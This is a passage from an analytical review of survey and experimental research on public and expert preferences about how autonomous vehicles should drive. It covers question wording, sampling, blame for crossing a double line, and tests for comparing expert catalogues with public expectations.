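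### What the function would do behind the cyclist

The weights for minor cases are better supported, with 18 tasks for 17 unknowns, though that leaves little room for error. They can't be compared directly with the weights for serious cases, because the two models may have different scales. The article compares them anyway. For example, it concludes from responsibility's larger weight in serious cases that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake.

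Ratios within each model are safer to compare. In serious cases, going from moderate distress to severe trauma lowers utility by 0.55, and going from full legality to a severe violation lowers it by 1.87. In minor cases, the drops are 1.46 and 1.01. Psychological harm therefore seems to matter far more, relative to legality, when nobody is badly hurt, although the figures for serious cases come from the same doubtful estimates.

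The function also applies to the double yellow line. Neither manoeuvre hurts anyone, so the harm-first rule does not decide between them. Crossing the line puts the AV on the wrong side of the road, which is the article's example of a severe violation and lowers utility by 1.01. If passing also relieves the cyclist of what the article calls low distress (momentary fear or nervousness), utility rises by 0.21. Waiting then has the higher utility by 0.80, which corresponds to a prediction that 69 percent of participants would choose it, so the AV would stay behind the cyclist.

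The car would stay behind even if the passenger were an hour late. Arrival time was on the researchers' longer list of attributes, but they left it out of the experiment, so the function gives delay no weight. The function also treats every harm as certain, whereas crossing the line carries only a small chance of meeting a car coming round the bend. Before using the function for everyday driving, a team would need to run new choice tasks that include both delay and risk. The feedback loop that the researchers propose for revising the weights would also have to add attributes.

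## How answers change with the question and the respondent

The Utrecht weights came mostly from students judging outcomes described as certain. Passengers, a national sample, or the same students judging uncertain outcomes might have produced different weights. Experiments on AVs give some idea of how large such shifts can be. Nearly all these experiments concern fatal crashes, so their percentages don't apply to a car behind a cyclist, but the ways a question can distort the answers probably do.

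### Citizens and customers

Himmelreich cites *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) on the gap between what people approve of and what they want for themselves. The paper reports six online surveys of Americans on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. In one survey, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, 259 participants rated how likely they would be to buy an AV, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people.

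The clearest evidence that answers depend on the respondent's role comes from a survey in which 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and how likely they were to buy it. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase.

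These answers are consistent. People can sincerely want other cars to save the larger number of people and their own car to save its passengers, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues call the situation a social dilemma.

In *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, Zackova and Romportl (2018) randomly assigned 430 Czech volunteers to answer a crash dilemma either as a passenger in the car or as a voter deciding how all such cars should work. They found the voter's version less biased and recommend it for public consultations.

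A role effect is a shift in answers that favours the role the respondent has been given. Someone answering as the late commuter would probably put more weight on delay, and someone answering as the cyclist more weight on passing distance. Better wording won't remove this difference, so researchers who need both roles should publish how far the answers differ between them.

### A missing answer

The Moral Machine made people choose which of two groups an AV should kill, so they could not answer that the car should ignore who the victims were. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested the effect of this restriction on 2,352 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. About half had to choose between two groups, such as men and women. The rest could also say that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. In the choice between men and women,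 87.7 percent of those forced to choose saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those offered the third option took it.

Both results could describe the same people. A forced choice records which option someone prefers but not how strongly, so a weak preference that nearly everyone shares looks like a strong one.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), the researchers behind the Moral Machine, replied in the same journal. *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. It argued that equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would then choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second survey, with 843 people, where the third option said that the car should decide who to save and who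 to kill without considering personal features. Support for that option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) went further and specified the rule the car would follow. They argue that the word "equally" specifies what a car should disregard but not what it should do. Their 102 participants saw a third option in which the car chose at random, alternated between the two kinds of victim, or took no action. Participants preferred this option 76 percent of the time when the car took no action, 67 percent when it chose at random and 61 percent when it alternated.

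| Third option | Chose it over men or women | Chose it over young or old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first survey) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding who to kill (Bigman and Gray, second survey) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a named rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support for ignoring gender barely depends on how the question describes it, but support for ignoring age falls from a large majority to a minority as the description becomes more concrete. The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole decline. A designer could rely on public support for ignoring gender, but not on support for ignoring age.

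Awad and colleagues also argue that Moral Machine users could have expressed indifference to age. Each pair of crashes differed in at least two ways, so someone who thought age irrelevant could decide on another feature. If millions had done so, age would have had almost no weight. This is true if everyone ignored age, but the published weights are averages. Suppose six in ten people ignored age and the other four always saved the younger group. The younger group would survive about 70 percent of the time, which looks like a clear public preference even though most people wanted age left out.

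Better evidence for their side comes from an optional page where users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender but not for age. The sliders clearly conflicted with users' earlier choices only on social status, where users had favoured high-status people in their choices but asked for equal treatment on the slider. But each slider started from an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, and people often stay close to a starting value. The pattern held among users who had moved the slider in question, but even they may have left it closer to the starting value than they would have on an empty scale.

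The option to wait in the cyclist scene needs the same care with wording. Researchers could tell half the respondents that the car "stays behind the cyclist" and the other half that it "holds up the four cars behind it". If the share who choose to wait depends heavily on the phrase, the survey has not yet measured a preference about waiting.

### Uncertain outcomes and the current lane

Real drivers rarely know who will be hurt. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, replaced guaranteed outcomes with probabilities in two studies with a total of 1,638 people. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, describes the first study, in which a pedestrian appears in front of a car driven by either a human or software. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of hitting the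 pedestrian. If it swerves, it misses the pedestrian but has either a 50 percent or an unknown chance of hitting a bystander.

When staying in the lane and swerving each carried a 50 percent risk of hitting someone, people leaned towards staying, so they cared about more than the expected number of victims. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, they wanted an AV to stay in its lane even with an 80 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, but they did not want the same of a human driver. More people said that an AV should never swerve, whatever the odds, than said this of a human driver.

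The preference for staying in the lane may be a bias towards leaving things as they are, but there are also good reasons for it. An engineer quoted by Meder and colleagues says that a car can control its braking much more precisely than a swerve, and other road users can plan around a car that keeps its course. Participants may not have believed the stated probabilities, which in principle already accounted for these advantages.

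For the car behind the cyclist, staying in the lane means waiting, while passing carries an unknown risk from beyond the bend. If respondents prefer the AV to keep to its current course, a choice model would show a constant in favour of waiting that delay, passing distance and line crossing don't explain. Researchers could test for this preference by starting the scene later, when the AV has already pulled out and must either complete the pass or drop back behind the cyclist. If respondents who wanted the AV to wait in the first scene want it to carry on in the second, they may care more about avoiding sudden changes than about the double line. The survey should also state the chance of meeting an oncoming car in some versions and leave it unknown in others, because respondents may answer differently when they know the risk.

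### Deaths caused by software

People may judge the same harm differently depending on who or what caused it. *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) surveyed 412 people in The Hague and Delft in spring 2018. Participants chose among transport policies for 2045 that differed in average travel time and in yearly deaths from three causes: human-driven cars, technical failures of AVs, and deliberate misuse of AVs, such as hacking.

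Before choosing, one randomly assigned group read the current Dutch figures of 600 deaths a year from human-driven cars and none from AVs. The other group read an expert's forecast in which AVs caused some deaths and human drivers caused fewer than 600. The table shows how much more weight participants gave to a death caused by an AV than to one caused by a human driver.

| Cause of death | Group shown current figures | Group shown a forecast |
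|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 54% more | 12% more (not significant) |
| Deliberate misuse | 122% more | 71% more |

If every AV death came from technical failure, the first column implies that AVs would have to cause 35 percent fewer deaths than human drivers to seem no worse ($1 - 1/1.54$). If every death came from misuse, the figure would be 55 percent. In Overakker's earlier Dutch study, a death from a software bug counted about four times as much as one caused by a human driver, which would require a reduction of about 75 percent. A regulator's safety threshold for AVs would therefore depend heavily on which study it used.

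Huang and colleagues think the extra weight comes partly from the starting point, because ten deaths feel worse when the previous number was zero than when it was 600. The random assignment supports the claim that the background figures matter, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Across all respondents, the weight of an AV death did not fall significantly as the forecast number of AV deaths rose. It fell significantly only after the researchers dropped the 41 percent of the forecast group who said they had not considered the forecast, and selecting people by what they say afterwards loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

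The forecasts also seem to have changed how people weighed travel time against deaths caused by human drivers. The published weights imply that people who saw current figures would give up about 0.3 percentage points of travel-time savings to prevent one such death, while those who saw a forecast would give up about 0.5. This difference, which the paper does not examine, suggests that a single page of background information can alter several trade-offs at once.

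A study that shows everyone the same background figures cannot detect this effect. Researchers should vary the figures at random and report the range of results, or use real figures and repeat the survey as they change. If Huang and colleagues are right about the starting point, the extra weight on AV deaths should shrink as such deaths become less unusual.

### Drawings, animations and virtual reality

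In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to 103 people as simple drawings and to 101 people as 3D animations. Both groups also read a description, so the study compares only the two visual formats. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten considerations was to the AV's decision.

In everyday scenes, the animation group gave less weight to avoiding damage to the car (3.11 against 3.81) and slightly more to physical harm (3.77 against 3.58). The researchers interpret this as a shift towards minimising harm. However, apart from car damage, every consideration with a significant difference scored higher in the animation group, including a pedestrian's social status, which has little to do with minimising harm. A vivid scene may instead make most considerations seem more relevant. The two groups also took part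 about a year apart, so something other than the format may have changed.

The animations also made ordinary driving look more dangerous. Half of the animation group's judgements correctly identified everyday scenes as non-critical, compared with 60 percent for the drawings. Perceived danger affects the ratings. *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), a related study with 100 participants, found that legality, damage to the car, and physical and psychological harm all differed in importance between critical and everyday scenes. With the drawings, for example, car damage scored 3.81 in everyday scenes and 2.01 in critical ones. If another 10 percent of viewers mistook an everyday scene for a critical one, the average would fall by about 0.18, only a quarter of the difference between the formats.

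Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) at Osnabrück University in Germany separated the effects of realism and virtual reality in *How does the method change what we measure?* Their 85 participants chose which of two obstacles a car should spare, sometimes in a rendered street and sometimes with text in place of the scenery. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second study with 93 people cut the time to just over a second. In every condition, participants spared children in about 90 percent of cases and elderly people in about 10 percent, and the format made little difference compared with age.

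Other experiments have found large differences between responses to text and virtual reality. In *Virtual Morality*, 10 percent of people who read about pushing a man off a footbridge to save others said they would do it, but 63.3 percent pushed him in virtual reality. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists a study of 40 people in which 95 percent sacrificed one person to save several in virtual reality, compared with 76 percent in text. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because classic dilemmas involve weighing a moral rule, such as not killing, against the number of lives saved, whereas most traffic dilemmas involve choosing which potential victim to spare.

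The scene with the car behind the cyclist also involves a trade-off between a rule and a benefit, so the format may matter more there than the Osnabrück results suggest. However, breaking a traffic rule is far less serious than pushing someone off a bridge.

More realistic scenarios don't always produce more considered answers. According to *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, some participants in virtual reality attributed their choice to error or impulse, which nobody did when answering on paper. Researchers can check for this by letting people confirm or change each choice after the scene ends. If many people change their choices, the experiment has measured reflexes, which are of little use for deciding how software should behave.

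### Volunteers and a national sample

Most of these participants were volunteers, such as online workers, students, or people approached near Dutch car parks. Bonnefon and colleagues found that younger people and men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so a sample with too many of either may make the public look more enthusiastic than it is.

*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) used a survey panel designed to reflect the Swedish population by sex, age and education. The researchers invited 2,500 members and analysed answers from 1,317. The sample closely matched the population in average age and in the share with a driving licence, but only 2 percent were unemployed, compared with 7 percent nationally. The researchers also could not check whether the nearly half of invitees missing from the results held different views.

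In the survey, a rock falls in front of an AV that cannot stop in time. If the car continues, its passengers die, and if it swerves, it kills the pedestrians on a crossing. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions and made ten choices as an impartial spectator, with one to five people on each side.

| Pedestrians | Choices that spared them | Respondents who always spared them | Respondents who never spared them |
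|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing lawfully | 78% | 53% | 8% |
| Adults crossing at a red light | 61% | 36% | 22% |
| Children crossing lawfully | 89% | 66% | 3% |

Someone who gives the same answer ten times may be following a principle or not reading the questions. Here the share who always spared the pedestrians changed a great deal between versions, so many of these respondents must have paid attention to who was crossing.

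The Swedish respondents answered very differently from the American volunteers. Only 23 percent of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of an AV sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian. The average Swedish respondent would sacrifice the passenger to save a single adult crossing lawfully, and would still favor the pedestrian until the car held about four people.

The preference for the current lane that Meder and colleagues found could explain much of the difference between the American and Swedish surveys. The difference therefore does not necessarily show that volunteers are more selfish than the general public, or Americans more selfish than Swedes. In the American survey the car had to swerve to save the pedestrian, while in the Swedish survey it saved the pedestrian by going straight on. In both, respondents on the whole wanted the car to keep its course when one life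 was at stake on each side. The Swedish model is also consistent with this explanation. Once there was someone on each side, an extra passenger and an extra pedestrian counted about equally, but it took several passengers to justify swerving.

Researchers can measure the effect of the sample by asking volunteers and a national sample the same questions. They can also reweight the volunteers' answers to match the population and see whether the results change, though reweighting, like quotas, accounts only for characteristics that researchers have measured.

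*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) is a closer parallel to the cyclist scene. It asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how an AV should position itself within its lane, given the likelihood and severity of possible accidents. Answers were strikingly similar across countries, and cyclists' answers did not differ significantly from those of other road users. If this also held for overtaking, a shortage of cyclists in a sample would matter less. But agreement on how to distribute risk does not show that cyclists and drivers would accept the same passing distance.

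### What people say and what they do

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when they have to live with the result. It can affect answers to even a perfectly worded question, because a respondent who accepts a 60-second delay in a survey doesn't have to wait the 60 seconds.

None of the surveys above measures this gap for AVs. The participants who answered Bonnefon and colleagues' purchase questions in 2015 could not buy either car, though people often cite their answers as evidence of consumer behaviour. Five years later, Awad and colleagues still relied on stated preferences, explaining that nobody could yet record actual consumer choices. Robotaxi services have since made some of those choices observable.

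Virtual reality doesn't close the gap between hypothetical and real choices. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove a simulated car towards a group of pedestrians, whom they could save by driving off a cliff. About half consistently chose the cliff even to save one person, and participants generally did so when the group had at least five people. But those who chose the cliff were in no real danger. Some participants also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group to stop the car.

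A little evidence suggests that hypothetical answers can match the choices people make when incentives are real. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz in which participants preferred random outcomes in both kinds of decision. However, experimenters cannot use a real crash as the incentive.

For the cyclist scene, the bias could go either way. People may claim to be more patient than they are, because patience with a cyclist sounds considerate. In the invented example from the previous section, respondents rated a full line crossing as bad as 40 seconds of delay. If real passengers minded delay twice as much as they said, the crossing would be only as bad as 20 seconds of delay. But a passenger who can read or work while the car drives may mind delay less than someone who imagines sitting behind the wheel.

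A robotaxi company could measure part of this gap by offering riders two legal places to get out, one near their destination and the other a short walk away but clear of cyclists, and varying the length of the walk at random. It would ask similar riders the same question in a survey. If 70 percent of survey respondents accepted a two-minute walk and 40 percent of riders given the real choice did, the gap for that decision would be 30 percentage points. The gap might be different for other decisions, such as whether to wait behind a cyclist.

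To test whether riding in an AV changes what people want, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a sample and give everyone the same choice tasks before and after. Comparing riders with people who have never used an AV wouldn't isolate the effect of riding, because those who distrust AVs tend to avoid them. For cyclists and pedestrians, researchers could survey districts before an AV service arrives and again a year later, alongside similar districts that still have no AVs. People who share the road with AVs may grow used to them, or notice faults that no survey had mentioned.

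### Unstable answers and real disagreement

Awad and colleagues leave open whether different methods measure one stable set of preferences or bring out different parts of preferences that people have not yet settled. The answer matters because better questions can help people who are confused or undecided, but cannot resolve disagreements about what people want.

The overall percentages don't show whether respondents are undecided or firmly divided. A survey in which 60 percent want the AV to cross the line and 40 percent want it to wait could reflect either. If every respondent had a 60 percent chance of choosing to cross each time, only about half would give the same answer twice, whereas everyone would if they belonged to two firm camps. Repeating the question, ideally with different wording and some days apart, shows which description is closer to the truth.

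Undecided respondents may need clearer information, a chance to discuss the scenario, or a more specific set of options. This seems partly true of whether a car should ignore age, since support for ignoring it depended so much on the alternative offered. Researchers would need to ask the same people the question in several wordings to be sure.

Disagreement about lawbreaking looks more durable. In Bigman and Gray's second survey, 53.1 percent wanted an AV to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, even though they could have asked it to ignore the difference. In the Swedish survey, where the adults crossed at a red light, 36 percent of respondents spared them in every choice and 22 percent never did. Both groups read the same text and answered consistently, so a clearer description of the traffic light would probably not make them agree.

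## Comparing expert catalogues with public expectations

When the public is divided over lawbreaking, no expert catalogue can match everyone's view. A company or regulator can still check whether a catalogue leaves out reasons people care about, and whether it would make the car do something most people reject. The two checks need different evidence, and a catalogue can do well on one and badly on the other.

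### Four tests

| Test | Question | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the public raise reasons that the experts missed? | Show people the scene and ask what the car should take into account | A reason keeps coming up that fits none of the categories |
| Meaning | Does "safe" mean the same to a cyclist and an engineer? | Show both groups the same passes and ask which are safe | The groups draw the line at different distances, or one reacts to something the other ignores |
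| Weight | Would both groups give up as much of one thing for another? | Run the same choice experiment with both and compare trade-off rates | The rates differ by more than a margin set in advance |
| Verdict | Do both groups choose the same action? | Ask both what the AV should do, over a range of delays and gaps | Most experts choose one action and most of the public another |

In the coverage test, people have to answer before they see the experts' list, because the list could suggest answers to them. If 5 percent of the public would raise a particular reason, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who would raise it ($1 - 0.95^{60}$). With 18 people, the size of the panel behind the thirteen-category catalogue, the chance is 60 percent.

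Broad categories make this test too easy to pass. Suppose a cyclist dislikes not knowing whether the car has detected them. A coder could file this under safety, comfort or interaction management and conclude that the catalogue covers it. A stricter test would count a reason as covered only if an AV following the category would address it, for example by slowing down visibly or moving out early.

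The meaning test matters because engineers usually define safety by quantities a car can measure. Suryana and colleagues describe United Nations guidelines that judge AVs against a "competent and careful" human driver, using measures such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision and the vehicle's position. An AV could score well on all three while overtaking the cyclist and still frighten them.

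Cyclists want, among other things, to know that a car has noticed them. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues (2018), in *Cyclists’ expectations when encountering automated vehicles*, showed 607 cyclists from 15 countries photographs of a car about to turn across their path. On a scale from 1 (unsure) to 10 (sure), their average confidence that the car had noticed them was 4.75 for an ordinary car and 4.97 for one marked "self-driving" on its door and bonnet. The marked car scored lower than the ordinary one among cyclists who had first read a negative description of AVs (4.72 against 4.88), and higher among those who had read a positive one (5.03 against 4.65). The differences are small, but they would not show up in time to collision, because the car was in the same place each time. No engineers answered these questions, so the study covers only the cyclists' half of a meaning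 test.

The weight test compares trade-off rates rather than the weights themselves, because the weights also depend on how consistently each group answers. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference matters, such as ten seconds of delay per line crossing. The groups pass the test if the confidence interval for the difference between their rates lies inside that margin. With a small expert panel, failing to find a significant difference would be weak evidence that the groups agree. With 18 experts, the margin of error on a percentage can be up to 23 points either way.

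The verdict test requires experts and the public to answer the same question in the same role. Suryana and colleagues asked their experts what road users *will* do, so most of those answers can't be compared with a survey about what the car *should* do.

### How a catalogue can pass the first test and fail the last

The catalogue passes the test of coverage in the cyclist scene if experts and the public name the same reasons: safety, legality and the time of everyone stuck behind the bicycle. It passes the test of meaning if they also agree that passing at 1.5 metres on a clear road is safe.

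Now suppose that a choice experiment gives both groups a weight of −0.02 per second of delay, but that crossing the line has a weight of −0.8 for the public and −0.3 for the experts. Crossing is therefore as bad as 40 seconds of delay for the public and 15 seconds for the experts. The AV can cross at once or wait for a legal passing place, and it will leave the cyclist the same room either way. These invented weights predict the following:

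| Extra delay from waiting | Public who want the AV to wait | Experts who want the AV to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 65% | 52% |
| 30 seconds | 55% | 43% |
| 60 seconds | 40% | 29% |

At any delay between 15 and 40 seconds, most of the public want the car to stay behind the cyclist and most experts want it to cross, even though nobody disputes any entry in the catalogue. A researcher who tested only delays of 10 and 60 seconds would miss this conflict, because the majorities in both groups agree at those delays.

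Experts and the public can also reach different verdicts when their weights are the same, because they may believe different things about the road. If experts think a car will come round the bend once in 100,000 passes and the public thinks once in 100, the public has good reason to be more cautious. Researchers can check for this by giving both groups the same figure. If their verdicts then match, the disagreement was about facts, and better traffic data might resolve it.

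### The Moral Machine and the German ethics code

No published study appears to have run all four tests. Most of the evidence concerns crashes, and the largest collection of public answers comes from the Moral Machine (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018).

The website showed visitors scenes of an unavoidable crash in which the car either stayed on course or swerved, and different characters died in each case. The scenes varied nine things: whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, humans or pets, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing lawfully. Each session had 13 scenes. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions, in ten languages.

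The site varied the characters at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

The researchers let anyone who heard of the site play, rather than drawing a sample of the public. Players who filled in the optional questionnaire were mostly men, college-educated, and in their twenties or thirties. With forty million answers, the averages have very little random error, but the large number of answers does not make the players representative of the general public.

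For the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues grouped countries with similar preferences and found three clusters:

| Cluster | Main members | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young |
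| Southern | Latin America, and France with some territories under French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The preference for sparing people who crossed lawfully was about equally strong in all three clusters, but players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. A survey about crossing a double line might therefore give different results in different countries, which is a reason to repeat the weight and verdict tests in each one.

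A year before these results came out, an expert commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 forbids software from distinguishing between potential victims of an unavoidable crash by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule.

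The Moral Machine does not show that most people would reject the German rule on age, although its players and the commission seem to reach opposite conclusions. The commission was writing a rule for every car, while the players were choosing who should die in one crash. The players also could not choose to ignore age, an option many people take when a survey offers it.

Participants in the Osnabrück simulations and the Swedish survey also preferred to spare children, though neither study repeated the experiment exactly. Since the Swedish sample was much closer to the general population, the preference is probably not limited to the people who visited the website. These studies do not test the three clusters, because all their participants lived in Europe.

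### How AV experts reason about crashes

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts about two crash scenarios. Thirty-three of the experts had direct experience of developing AVs, ten worked more generally on AI, automation or traffic, and three worked for regulators. In one scenario, an AV rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of an AV, and the AV can either hit the boulder and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

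The interviewers first asked what the experts would want to know about the two pedestrians, without suggesting any features. They then changed the details, for example by adding people or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the experts' minds. Thirteen experts kept their view in both scenes, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in only one. Another eleven wavered without committing, and six avoided the question.

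| Reason for keeping or changing a view | Experts |
|---|---|
| Saving more lives | 17 |
| Obeying the rules of the road | 10 |
| Who is responsible for the risk | 10 |
| A victim's character or value to society | 5 |
| Protecting the AV's occupant | 3 |

These counts don't measure how important each reason is. The interviewers improvised their follow-up questions, so the experts did not all respond to the same changes. Milford and colleagues say they cannot rank one feature against another.

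The interviews help with coverage because they let people explain themselves. Eight experts refused to sacrifice the pedestrian on the pavement, however many people were in the car, because the occupants had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One applied this even to children in the car, reasoning that their parents had accepted the risk for them. Moral Machine players could favour pedestrians over passengers, but the site recorded only their choices, so nobody knows how many did so for this reason. Age was not one of the experts' five main reasons, which could reflect a real difference from the players or just the way the interviews went.

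Milford and colleagues argue that the experts who wanted to save more lives were directly opposed to the German code, because its Rule 2 puts protecting people above "all other utilitarian considerations". This seems too strong, since Rule 2 can be read as placing human safety above benefits such as convenience, and Rule 9 allows for reducing the number of injuries. The five experts who would consider a victim's character conflict much more clearly with the code. One said that, if forced to choose, the car should hit a paedophile rather than a good person. Survey respondents who disagreed with the German commission could therefore still agree with some of the people who build AVs.

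### Blame for crossing the line

For everyday driving, the closest public evidence comes from three experiments led by psychologists at Cardiff University. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports how people in the UK judged vehicles that crossed or did not cross the centre line of the road. Each participant read nine scenes, including ones with a cyclist slowing traffic, a pedestrian stepping out, an ambulance stuck in a queue and a tow truck blocking the lane.

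The driver in every scene was a professional with an impeccable safety record for some participants and an autonomous system with an equally good record for the rest. After each scene, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they blamed the driver or system and how much they would trust it in future.

| What the vehicle did | Participants | Blame, AV and human | Trust, AV and human |
|---|---|---|---|
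| Crossed a broken line, which is legal when safe | 129 | No significant difference overall | 5.2 and 7.3 |
| Crossed a solid double line, against the law | 152 | 4.5 and 3.9 | 3.9 and 6.2 |
| Refused to cross a solid double line | 171 | Higher for the AV | 5.6 and 7.4 |

Participants blamed the AV more than the human both when it broke the law and when it refused to, so a developer can't avoid the extra blame by choosing one policy over the other. The size of the difference for refusing is uncertain because the article appears to contain a misprint. It gives average blame as 3.86 for AVs and 2.83 for humans, which would put the overall average at about 3.3, but it also gives 3.54 after bad outcomes and 1.52 after good ones, which would put it at about 2.5. The reported significance test implies a gap of roughly 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the direction of the result is probably right.

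The outcome affected blame much more than who was driving. When the vehicle illegally crossed the double line, average blame was 5.5 if it then had a collision and 2.9 if it narrowly avoided one. Events outside the driver's control, such as another car backing out of a driveway, determined which happened. Participants also read what would have happened if the vehicle had stayed in its lane. In the near-miss versions, staying would have turned out worse, which made crossing look wise.

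These ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a verdict test. An AV has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, and someone can blame a car for a crash and still think it was right to pull out. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to judge the decision before revealing the outcome. Asking AV experts the same question would allow a real comparison with the public.

The experiments suggest that people want a good reason for crossing. When the story ended in a near miss, participants blamed the vehicle more in situations without urgency, such as being stuck behind a cyclist, than in emergencies. This fits the principle that Suryana and colleagues drew from their interviews, that breaking the law must serve more than the passenger's convenience. But the emergencies differed from the non-urgent situations in many other ways, and the experiments did not vary whether the passenger or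 the drivers behind would benefit.

Crossing the double line drew more blame than refusing to cross it, but Zhang and colleagues rightly warn against relying on this comparison to conclude that people prefer AVs to wait. Crossing could end in a collision with minor injuries, while the bad result of waiting was sometimes only congestion.

It may be as necessary to test what people understand by "legal" as what they understand by "safe". Zhang and colleagues describe crossing a solid double line as illegal in the UK whatever the circumstances, but one of the British experts in the interview study pointed out that drivers may cross it to pass a cyclist who is moving slowly enough. Some people may blame an AV for breaking the law when it is acting within an exception they don't know about.

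### The one direct comparison

The British project Driverless Futures appears to be the only one to have asked AV experts and the public the same questions about how AVs should drive. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) report surveys of 4,860 people in the UK and 1,890 in the United States, and a shortened version given to 80 people they loosely call experts. Most of the questions were general statements that respondents could agree or disagree with.

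| Statement | Experts who agree | UK public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| AVs should stick to the formal rules of the road in all situations | 36% | 80% |
| AVs should be allowed to break the formal rules in some situations | 57% | 17% |
| AVs should drive more cautiously than human drivers | 51% | 77% |
| It must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself | 46% | 86% |
| Companies must be able to explain what their AVs do | 75% | 91% |

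The American public was closer to the British public than to the experts on breaking rules, with 28 percent in favour of allowing it and 67 percent wanting AVs always to comply. (The expert report also gives the British figure for strict compliance as 70 percent in one place, but the full UK report confirms 80.)

The small number of experts can't explain the gap of 40 percentage points between them and the British public on allowing AVs to break rules. About 73 experts answered, so the random error on their 57 percent is roughly 11 points either way. The makeup of the sample is a bigger problem. The researchers invited 48 of the experts directly and found the other 32 through two Reddit forums. Only 37 said they worked on developing the technology, and 35 described themselves as interested observers, sometimes alongside another role. Nearly 90 percent were men.

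The gap may therefore reflect enthusiasm for technology more than expertise. On general questions, such as whether they would feel comfortable riding in an AV, the experts answered much like the 10% of men in the public surveys who were most optimistic about technology. If those men also want AVs to be free to break rules, the experts' knowledge of how AVs work may explain little of the gap.

Respondents also have to imagine the situation for themselves. An expert who agrees that AVs should break rules "in some situations" may be thinking of a car making way for an ambulance, while someone who disagrees may be picturing a car running a red light. Both might give the same answer if asked about passing a slow cyclist on an empty road. An apparent failure of the verdict test could therefore be partly a failure of the meaning test, and only questions about a specific scene can separate the two.

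The British public seems to apply a stricter standard to AVs than to people. In a companion report on the UK survey, Tennant and colleagues found that 42 percent thought human drivers sometimes need to break the rules, while 17 percent would let AVs do so. The Cardiff participants also blamed an AV more than a human for the same illegal crossing. One explanation is that people doubt the software's judgement. In the UK survey, 60 percent thought AVs would drive less well because they lack human common sense, a view that only 31 percent of the experts shared. If that explains the gap, seeing AVs handle awkward situations well might make some of the public more permissive, though not those who think a machine should never break the law.

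The surveys also point to reasons that the thirteen categories may not cover. One is the demand that companies be able to explain what their AVs do. This could affect driving, since a company that takes it seriously might rule out any manoeuvre it could not explain afterwards. Another is responsibility. One British respondent wrote that "there's needs to be someone to take responsibility", and a person with that worry might want the AV to stay behind the cyclist until it is clear who would be responsible for a crash on the wrong side of the line.

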